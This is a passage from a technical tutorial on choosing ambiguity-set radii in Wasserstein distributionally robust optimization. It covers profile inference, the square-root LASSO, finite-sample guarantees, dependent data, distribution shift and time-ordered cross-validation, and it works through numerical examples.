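With the profile radius, the probability that x\* is optimal for some distribution in the ball tends to at least 1 − β as N grows. In the regression problems that Blanchet and colleagues study, the DRO decision is also optimal for some distribution in the ball, so it lies in the same confidence region as x\*. This is useful for estimating x\*, but it is a different guarantee from reliability. The 2016 paper proves only that the certificate is within a constant times N^(−1/2) of the lowest achievable expected cost, with a probability that tends to at least 1 − 2β.

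In the price-prediction example, the certificate is (s + ε)², where s is the sample standard deviation. It fails if s is too low by more than ε, but the method chose ε to cover the error in the mean, not the error in s. For large N, the 95% radius gives a reliability of about 99.7% with normal data, but only about 92% with exponential data, where s is much noisier.

The gap can be much wider for a cost that isn't smooth. A newsvendor's g takes only two values, depending on whether demand exceeds the order. Moving a few samples from just one side of the order to the other is enough to correct g's average, so the type-1 distance R shrinks as 1/N. If demand is uniform between 0 and 100, the 95% radius for 1,000 samples is about 0.036. That adds 0.11 to the certificate, but the standard error of the average cost is 0.68, so the certificate holds only about half the time. This example violates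 the 2016 paper's smoothness conditions, and the tutorial cites extensions of the limit law to such cases. Even a correct limit law doesn't make the certificate reliable, because the method is designed to protect the decision.

### The square-root LASSO

Profile inference gives an especially simple radius for the square-root LASSO, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. For coefficients θ, it minimises

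√(mean squared error) + λ·(|θ₁| + … + |θ_d|).

Blanchet and colleagues show that this is a DRO problem with a type-2 ball. The adversary can change the d inputs but not the outcome, and the distance between two sets of inputs is the largest difference in any single input. The penalty weight λ then equals the radius ε.

At the true coefficients, g is proportional to the noise times the inputs. Doubling the noise doubles both the error in the average of g and the effect on g of moving an input, so the same movement still corrects the error. The exact limit law also involves the true coefficients, so the paper replaces it with an upper bound that holds whatever their values. This bound depends on the inputs and the shape of the noise distribution, but not on the noise variance.

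For normal noise and inputs scaled to have a mean square of 1, the radius is

ε = √(π/(π − 2)) · z/√N ≈ 1.66·z/√N,

where z is the 1 − β/(2d) quantile of the standard normal distribution. With 300 inputs, 350 samples and β = 5%, z is 3.77 and ε is 0.33. Doubling the number of inputs raises ε by less than 5%. The paper's own summary formula omits the square root around π/(π − 2), which makes the radius 66% larger than its theorem requires.

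A similar rule for regularised logistic regression uses a type-1 ball and sets ε to the 1 − β quantile of ‖Z‖ divided by √N, where Z is a normal random vector with the same second moments as the inputs. For ten independent inputs with variance 1, the Euclidean norm and 1,000 samples, ε is 0.135, the same as for the linear cost.

Blanchet and colleagues compared the profile radius with cross-validation on simulated data. Only three inputs affected the outcome. The noise variance was 100, so no prediction can have an expected squared error below 100. They repeated each experiment 100 times and measured the error on 10,000 test samples. The table shows the averages for 300 inputs and includes ordinary least squares, which has no penalty, for comparison.

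| Training samples | Profile radius | Cross-validation | Ordinary least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 122.6 | 117.3 | 702.7 |
| 700 | 118.0 | 115.5 | 178.4 |
| 3,500 | 108.4 | 113.8 | 114.8 |
| 10,000 | 106.0 | 112.8 | 107.7 |

Cross-validation did slightly better on the smaller datasets, and the profile radius did better on the larger ones. The last row may reflect the way cross-validation was set up more than the method itself, since a search that included very small penalties should have done about as well as ordinary least squares. The results with 600 inputs are hard to interpret because several of the average test errors are below 100.

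The certificate exceeded 100 in 96% to 98% of the simulations, against a target of 95%. Exceeding 100 is easier than being reliable, because a reliable certificate must exceed the true expected error of the fitted coefficients, which is above 100.

On a real dataset of 442 diabetes patients with 64 predictors, models trained on 142 of the patients had an average test error of 0.60 with the profile radius, 0.57 with cross-validation and 1.38 with ordinary least squares. So the profile radius is slightly less accurate than cross-validation on small datasets, but the user only has to fit the model once.

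### An application to portfolio choice

*Bayesian Distributionally Robust Merton Problem with Nonlinear Wasserstein Projections* (Blanchet, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to an investor who rebalances continuously. In Merton's classical model, the investor maximises the expected utility of final wealth and knows each asset's drift (its average rate of return). Over days or weeks, the drift is much harder to estimate than the volatility. The paper therefore treats the volatility as known and gives the drift a prior distribution, estimated from average returns over past time windows.

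The ambiguity set is a Wasserstein ball around this prior, and the adversary picks one prior from it at the start. In standard robust control, the adversary can choose a new bad drift at every instant, so the pessimism compounds over time and makes the control very cautious.

The radius again comes from a distance between the estimated distribution and a set of distributions that satisfy a condition. In ordinary profile inference, an expected value must be zero, so the condition is linear in Q. The investor's optimal utility is a nonlinear function of the prior, so the paper develops a version of the method for nonlinear conditions.

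In simulations and on real data, the resulting portfolios were less pessimistic than those from standard robust control with matched radii. With frequent rebalancing, they also did better than a single-period robust mean-variance portfolio. The investor must commit to the strategy at the start, and the approach suits only assets whose volatility stays roughly constant over the investment period.

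### Guarantees for finite samples

Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, objects that profile inference is valid only as N goes to infinity with the dimension fixed, while users turn to robust methods when they have little data. His own results hold at any sample size. They assume that for some constant τ, every distribution Q satisfies

W(Q, P) ≤ √(τ · KL divergence of Q from P).

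For the type-1 distance, such a τ exists exactly when the tails of P are no heavier than a normal distribution's. If the data lie in a set of diameter D, Gao gives τ = 2D², though D²/2 is enough by Pinsker's inequality.

For a single decision whose cost has slope at most κ, the argument is short:

1. The sample average can be too low by κε only if the empirical distribution resembles some Q whose expected cost is κε below that of P.
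2. Any such Q is at a Wasserstein distance of at least ε from P, so its KL divergence from P is at least ε²/τ.
3. By a bound from large-deviation theory, the probability of this is at most exp(−N·ε²/τ).

Setting this probability equal to β gives ε = √(τ·ln(1/β)/N), whatever the dimension of ξ. To cover every decision, Gao places a grid of spacing 1/N over the decision set and applies the bound at each grid point. If there are n grid points, the radius becomes

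ε = √(τ·(ln(1/β) + ln n)/N),

and the failure probability is at most β + 1/N. The certificate also needs a small extra term of order 1/N, because the chosen decision may lie between grid points. The result for the type-1 ball requires that ξ can take arbitrarily large values in the model and that the cost reaches its steepest slope far out.

The relevant dimension is now that of the decision, since ln n is roughly proportional to the number of decision variables. With ten decision variables in a set of diameter 1, 1,000 samples, τ = D²/2 and a total failure probability of 5%, Gao's radius is 0.20·D, compared with the coverage radius of 0.88·D for nine uncertain quantities. But for the retailer in an earlier section, who sets a thousand parameters in response to one uncertain demand, Gao's radius would be 1.95·D, which is too large to be useful, while the one-dimensional coverage formula gives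 0.043·D. A finer measure of complexity in Gao's paper reduces the dependence on the number of variables for some problems, and sometimes removes it.

Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023), in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, remove the extra term. They assume that the data lie in a known bounded convex set and that the costs are twice differentiable with well-behaved derivatives. For a type-2 ball, the certificate is then valid for every decision with probability at least 1 − β if ε lies between

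C·√((1 + ln(1/β))/N)

and an upper limit that barely depends on N. The upper limit comes from a critical radius, which is roughly the distance from a typical outcome to the outcomes with the highest cost, for the decision where that distance is smallest. Beyond the critical radius, the adversary can move all the probability to the worst outcomes for at least one decision, and the worst-case cost no longer depends on the data.

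They also assume that no decision has a cost that is flat at every outcome possible under P. For example, suppose the price is 4 or 14 euros with equal probability, and the cost is 0 up to a price of 13.9 and then climbs smoothly to 1 at 14, so that it is flat at both possible prices. With 1,000 samples, the share of high prices is too low by more than 0.026 about 5% of the time. To correct a shortfall of 0.026, the adversary must be able to move that share of the probability over a distance of 10. This requires a type-1 radius of 0.26, but a type-2 radius of √(0.026·10²) ≈ 1.6. A hundred times as much data divides the type-1 radius by ten but the type-2 radius by only about three, because the type-2 radius shrinks as N^(−1/4).

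*Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (Le and Malick, 2024) covers such costs. Its theorem applies to any continuous cost on a bounded set, including those of neural networks with kinks in their activation functions, as long as the family of costs is not too rich and the critical radius is positive. Le and Malick measure the radius by the transport cost itself and prove that a constant times N^(−1/2) is enough. For a type-2 ball, the transport cost is the squared distance, so the corresponding distance shrinks as N^(−1/4), as in the example.

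Unlike Azizian and colleagues, they write the constant out. At confidence level 1 − β, it is

48·(F + 1/λ)·(I + 2/λ) + (2F/λ)·√(2·ln(2/β)).

F is the largest absolute cost, and I measures the richness of the family of costs. For a smooth family with p parameters, I grows as √p. The quantity λ is a lower bound on how fast the worst-case cost rises with the radius. It must be positive because a larger ball can make up for sampling error only if it raises the worst-case cost.

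These constants are too large for most practical uses. The theorem also requires a minimum sample size, and its formulas imply that at β = 5% this minimum is never below about 12,800 and can be far higher. For logistic regression, Le and Malick derive a lower bound on λ that shrinks exponentially as the data or the coefficients grow in magnitude. With data in a ball of diameter 2 and coefficients of length 1, the bound is about 0.015, which raises the minimum to about 190 billion samples.

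### Which constants the data can supply

Each of these methods avoids the exponent and moment of the tail that the coverage formula needed, but each requires something else.

| Method | What the user needs | Where it can come from |
|---|---|---|
| Linear cost | covariance of ξ | the data, if N is large |
| Profile inference | covariance of g and its sensitivity to ξ | the data, if N is large |
| Gao | τ, the size of the decision set, and how fast the cost changes with the decision | τ from a known range, not from the data; the others from the problem |
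| Azizian and colleagues | the constant C and the critical radius | the theorem gives no value for C; the data can help estimate the critical radius |
| Le and Malick | F, I, λ and the critical radius | F and I from the problem; λ and the critical radius depend on P, with bounds for linear and logistic regression |

Estimating a covariance is much easier than estimating the moment A, but the earlier impossibility result still applies. If the data are 100 zeros, the sample variance is zero, and so is the estimated radius for a linear cost. The first two rows therefore give large-sample approximations, which may need a very large sample to be accurate when extreme outcomes are possible but rare.

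The finite-sample theorems are most useful for showing how fast the radius can shrink as the sample grows. For example, a user who has tuned a type-1 radius on 1,000 samples has good reason to halve it when the dataset grows to 4,000. Azizian et al. and Le and Malick both end their papers by calling for an efficient way to select the radius, which their theorems don't provide.

### The case for covering the whole distribution

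Unlike a radius fitted to one cost, a ball that contains P gives a valid certificate for every cost function. A power company could compute one ball for next year's prices, and each department could use it for its own decisions, including ones nobody had in mind when the company collected the data. The departments could also try any number of models without adjusting β.

Blanchet and colleagues, however, had earlier objected that a coverage radius ignores the loss function. The 2016 paper adds that estimating a distribution takes far more data than estimating the best decision, because a distribution has infinitely many degrees of freedom and the best decision has finitely many. Most users have only one problem to solve, so they gain little from a ball that is valid for every loss function.

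A user can also protect several costs at once without making the ambiguity set large enough to contain P. In the ten-dimensional example, a radius of 0.135 was enough for every linear cost. If the user chooses K cost functions in advance, they can compute a radius for each with a failure probability of β/K and use the largest radius.

A smaller radius may no longer protect the decision when the cost can adapt to individual samples. Suppose the cost in the ten-dimensional example is the distance from ξ to the nearest observed sample. Its sample average is zero, so at a radius of 0.135 the certificate is at most 0.135, while the true expected cost is at least 1.4. A very flexible prediction model can behave similarly if it fits every training point but predicts badly between them. Le and Malick say it is unclear whether a dimension-free guarantee is possible for costs that a fixed set of parameters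 can't describe. For such models, a small radius may give a certificate far too low.

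## When the data are dependent or the distribution changes

The guarantees so far assume that the N samples are independent and that future outcomes follow the same distribution as past ones. Daily prices and demands often violate both assumptions, and either violation makes the usual radius too small. N dependent samples contain less information than N independent ones. If the distribution changes, the samples come from the old distribution, and collecting more of them doesn't help.

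### Repeated samples

Suppose the market sets a new independent price every ten days, but the factory records the price every day. Its 1,000 records are then 100 draws, each repeated ten times. The records have the same empirical distribution as the 100 draws alone, so the distance from P is also the same, and the correct radius is the one for 100 samples. In general, if every observation appears k times, the effective sample size is N/k.

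For prices in a range of length D, the one-dimensional formula gives a 95% radius of 0.043·D for 1,000 independent samples and 0.136·D for 100. If the price is 4 or 14 euros with equal probability, a factory that has only 100 independent samples but uses the radius for 1,000 gets 63% coverage instead of 95%.

The error matters less in high dimensions, where the coverage radius barely depends on N. If each observation appears ten times in the data, the radius needs to be 3.2 times as large at m = 1 but only 1.26 times as large at m = 10.

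### What is proved for dependent data

In real data, each observation often resembles the last few. Fournier and Guillin treat this case with a mixing condition. Let ρ_n be an upper limit on the correlation between any function of one observation and any function of the observation n steps later. If the sequence is stationary and the ρ_n have a finite sum, the average Wasserstein distance between P and the empirical distribution falls at the same rate as for independent data.

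The proof compares the two distributions on nested grids of cubes, as before. For independent data, the share of the sample in a cube F has variance P(F)(1 − P(F))/N. Dependence multiplies this by at most

1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …).

This factor doesn't grow with N, so it changes only the constant. In the example with repeated prices, the variance is exactly ten times as large.

Fournier and Guillin prove a similar result for Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one. The effect of the starting point must fade fast enough, and the starting distribution must not be too concentrated compared with the long-run distribution. Their rate has m(1 + 1/r) in place of m, where a larger r means a less concentrated starting distribution. If the starting density is at most a constant times the long-run density, r can be arbitrarily large, which brings the rate as close as desired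 to the rate for independent data.

Both results bound only the average distance, and their constants are unspecified. Fournier and Guillin say that concentration inequalities might be possible but should be much more complicated to prove. Without such an inequality, a user who knew a bound on the average distance could use Markov's inequality, which gives a radius equal to that bound divided by β, or 20 times the bound at β = 5%.

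Concentration results exist for some kinds of dependence. Boissard proves deviation bounds in type-1 distance for contracting Markov chains, whose transitions bring different starting points closer together. Mirmominov and Wiesel (2025), in *Convergence of the adapted empirical measure for mixing observations*, explain that the original proof doesn't carry over to mixing data because the number of samples in a cube no longer follows a binomial distribution and randomizing the sample size no longer works. They instead extend the bounded-difference inequality to mixing data.

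Their main results concern the adapted Wasserstein distance, which compares the distributions of whole paths and rules out transport plans that use future information. It is never smaller than the ordinary Wasserstein distance, so their bounds also apply to an ordinary ball centred on data rounded to a grid. But convergence is very slow. If each observation is a day of 24 hourly prices, the average distance falls as N^(−1/25), so halving it takes about 34 million times as much data. The bound on the variation can also be pessimistic. For the ten-day prices, 1,000 records give the same bound as 10 independent ones, although they contain as much information as 100 independent ones.

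A certificate for a single cost is easier to correct. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* (2026) uses a version of Hoeffding's inequality for Markov chains. For a bounded cost fixed in advance, the margin for sampling error grows by a factor of

√((1 + λ)/(1 − λ)),

where λ is between 0 and 1 and measures how slowly the chain forgets its current state. The effective sample size is then N(1 − λ)/(1 + λ). In a simple autoregressive model with normal shocks, λ is the correlation between successive values. If successive daily prices have a correlation of 0.8, then 1,000 days are worth about 111 independent ones, and the margin is three times as large. The factor from the mixing condition is also 9 in this model. Using 111 in place of N in a coverage formula is therefore a reasonable rule of thumb, but it isn't a theorem.

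Li, Sutter and Kuhn (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Markovian Data*, derive guarantees for correlated samples from a finite-state Markov chain directly from large-deviation theory. The worst-case problem is nonconvex, and its number of variables is proportional to the square of the number of states. Their algorithm efficiently finds a stationary point, which may not be the worst case.

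### Carrying old samples forward

Sometimes the user knows how the distribution changes. Suppose identical drones follow known equations of motion from random starting points, and a sensor measures each drone once, at a different time. The user wants the distribution of their positions at a later time T. Pooling the raw measurements would mix distributions from different times.

*Data-driven ambiguity sets with probabilistic guarantees for dynamic processes* instead uses the equations to compute where each drone will be at time T. If the drones are independent and the equations are exact, the computed positions are independent samples from the distribution at T, so the usual radius for bounded data applies. The motion may spread the drones apart, which increases the diameter of the set of possible positions, and the radius grows in proportion to that diameter. Observing for longer therefore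 shrinks the radius only if the diameter grows more slowly than N^(1/max(m,2)).

If the equations are only approximate, carrying older samples forward to time T produces larger errors. The radius needs an extra term equal to the average of these errors. Suppose a one-dimensional position has a range of 20 at time T, the user takes one sample per minute, and the error in carrying a sample forward by s minutes is at most e^(0.01s) − 1. The table shows the 95% radius when the user keeps only the latest N samples.

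| Samples kept | Sampling part | Error from the equations | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.8 | 0.3 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 3.4 |
| 200 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| 400 | 1.4 | 12.4 | 13.8 |

Beyond about 115 samples, adding older ones makes the radius larger.

Boskos and colleagues extend the method to measurements that are noisy and show only part of the state, such as the voltage of a battery but not its charge. The system is linear, its matrices may change over time, and random disturbances affect it at every step. The user needs repeated measurements from N independent runs of the system. The method has three steps:

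1. For each run, simulate the system alongside the measurements. At every step, correct the simulated state in proportion to the gap between the predicted and the actual measurement.
2. Centre the ball on the N estimated states at the final time.
3. Add two radii. The first covers the distance from P to the empirical distribution of the true states, as if the user could see them. The second covers the distance from the true states to the estimates, which is at most the average estimation error.

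If the two parts hold with probabilities 1 − β₁ and 1 − β₂, the coverage is at least (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂). For a given coverage level, the user can choose the β₁ and β₂ that give the smallest total radius.

The first radius tends to zero as N grows, but the second doesn't, because every run has its own estimation error and averaging over more runs doesn't remove it. Once more runs stop helping, better sensors would still reduce the second radius. If the measurements contain enough information about the state, the second radius stays bounded however long the system runs.

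The user can also carry a finished ball forward. Multiplying every state by a matrix A stretches distances by at most its norm ‖A‖, and a disturbance of average size at most q moves the mass by at most q on average. This gives

new radius = ‖A‖ · old radius + q.

With ‖A‖ = 0.9 and q = 0.05, a radius of 0.3 grows to 0.43 after ten steps and never exceeds 0.5. With ‖A‖ = 1.1, the same radius reaches 1.6 after ten steps and keeps growing. If the first ball contains the true distribution, all the later ones do too, so the user doesn't have to lower β for each step.

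### A shift of unknown form

Usually there are no equations for how the distribution will change. Let P be the distribution that generated the data and P′ the one that will generate future outcomes, and suppose that W(P, P′) is at most δ. By the triangle inequality,

W(P̂, P′) ≤ W(P̂, P) + W(P, P′) ≤ ε + δ

whenever the ball of radius ε contains P. A ball of radius ε + δ therefore contains P′ with probability at least 1 − β.

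The same rule works for the smaller radii in the previous section when the slope formula for the worst-case cost applies. Moving from P to P′ raises a decision's expected cost by at most κδ, and adding δ to the radius raises the decision's certificate by exactly κδ.

With 1,000 independent prices between 0 and 20 euros and an average of 9, the factory's 95% radius was 0.86, and it bought on the spot market. If it allows for a shift of 0.5 euros, the radius rises to 1.36, which is above 1, so it signs the contract. If it allows for a shift of more than 1 euro, it signs the contract however many past prices it collects, as long as their average stays at 9.

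In general, the radius can't be smaller than the shift. *Don't Look Back in Anger* (Keehan, Anderson and Wiesemann, 2025) gives a simple example in which every past outcome was the same and the next distribution is at a distance δ from that outcome. No ball around the data with a radius below δ then contains the next distribution.

### Where δ can come from

The training data have the same distribution whether the future shift is zero or enormous, so a rule that computes δ from them will give the same answers in both cases. Even infinitely many samples would reveal only P. The user therefore has to assume something about how the future distribution is related to P.

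One option is to assume that future shifts will resemble past ones. The user divides the history into periods, such as years, measures the Wasserstein distance between the data from each period and the next, and sets δ to the largest distance. If the true shifts are exchangeable, the next one exceeds the largest of ten past shifts with probability at most 1/11, or about 9%, by the ranking argument behind conformal calibration. This probability adds to β.

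The measured distances also contain sampling error. Even two samples from the same distribution differ, and on average the measured distance is at least as large as the true shift. With 250 independent prices per year and a range of 20 euros, each year's sampling error is at most 1.7 euros with at least 95% probability. An error of that size could hide a shift that matters or create the appearance of one that never happened. In high dimensions, sampling error can make up nearly all of the measured distance.

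Expert judgement is easier to use if the user translates δ into concrete events. A δ of 0.5 euros allows every price to rise by 0.5 euros, or a price to be 40 euros higher with probability 1.25%. An expert can describe several plausible changes, and the user can compute the distance for each and take the largest as δ.

A user who can't settle on a value for δ can instead find the value at which the decision changes and judge whether a shift that large is plausible. This is easier than naming the largest possible shift. With ε = 0.86, the factory's decision changes when δ reaches 0.14 euros. A shift of that size is clearly plausible here, so the case for the spot market is weak.

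### When the distribution drifts gradually

If the distribution moves a little every day, recent samples are more relevant than old ones, but using only recent samples leaves a small sample. Keehan and colleagues analyse this trade-off for independent samples, one per period, that may each come from a different distribution. They give sample t a weight w_t and centre the ball on the weighted empirical distribution. The single shift δ becomes the weighted average of the distances between the samples' distributions and the next period's distribution, and N becomes the effective sample size 1/Σw_t².

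Suppose the distribution of spot prices moves by at most 0.01 euros a day, within a range of 20 euros. Combining their argument with the one-dimensional bound on the average distance from an earlier section gives these 95% radii for equal weights on the latest days:

| Days used | Allowance for drift | Sampling part | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.3 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| 228 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 1.1 | 6.1 |

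The best window is 228 days, and using all 1,000 days gives a larger radius than using 50. Halving the drift rate lengthens the best window by about 60% but shrinks the radius by only 21%.

Weights that decline linearly with a sample's age do slightly better than a window. In this example, letting them reach zero after about 330 days lowers the radius to 3.3. Keehan and colleagues prove that, for the type-1 and type-2 distances, these triangular weights are at least as good as a window or exponential smoothing by the criterion they optimise. Their result applies when the possible drift grows in proportion to a sample's age, as it does here. They leave samples that are both drifting and dependent as an open problem.

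### Validating in time order

Standard cross-validation hides both problems because it assigns samples to folds at random. With the ten-day prices and five random folds, almost every validation price also has a copy in the training data. Decisions that fit the training prices too closely then score well in validation, so the chosen radius tends to be too small. Keeping all copies of a price in the same fold solves this. For data whose dependence fades gradually, the user can validate on blocks of consecutive days and leave a gap between training and validation.

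Random folds also spread any change in the distribution evenly over the training and validation parts. Suppose spot prices average 8 euros for 500 days and then 11 euros for the next 500. In a random split, both parts average about 9.5 euros. Buying on the spot market then appears to cost 9.5 euros, compared with 10 for the contract, so cross-validation picks a radius below 0.5. If prices stay at their new level, the factory pays an average of 11 euros on the spot market when the contract would have cost 10.

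The user should instead imitate the way the decision will be made:

1. Pick a date partway through the history.
2. For each candidate radius, solve the DRO problem using only data from before that date, and record the decision's cost on the next outcome.
3. Move forward one period and repeat until the data run out.
4. Choose the radius with the lowest total cost, and solve the problem again with all the data.

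If the factory starts this procedure on day 501, the average of all earlier prices stays below 10 throughout. With a radius of zero, the factory therefore keeps buying on the spot market at an average price of 11, whereas with a radius of 2 or more it signs the contract from the start and pays 10. The procedure picks a radius of 2 or more, which also leads to the right decision for day 1,001.

Keehan and colleagues tuned both the radius and the drift this way in a simulated newsvendor problem with 100 past demands. They placed orders for periods 71 to 100 using only earlier demands, then tested the best settings on period 101. Over 3,000 simulations with a single product, SAA did best when demand barely drifted, because tuning sometimes allowed for drift that wasn't there. With at least moderate drift, their weighted DRO method did best. With ten products whose purchase probabilities could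 each change by up to 5 percentage points per period, its cost was about 11% lower than that of exponential smoothing without a ball, and about 15% lower when the changes could reach 10 points.

A radius tuned in time order already allows for some drift, so adding a δ estimated from the same history would count that drift twice. Adding more is justified only for changes larger than any in the validation periods, which the scores do not reflect. The scores can also be noisy, because consecutive validation costs are often correlated. If the correlation from one day to the next is 0.8, 30 days of validation provide only about as much information as three independent days.
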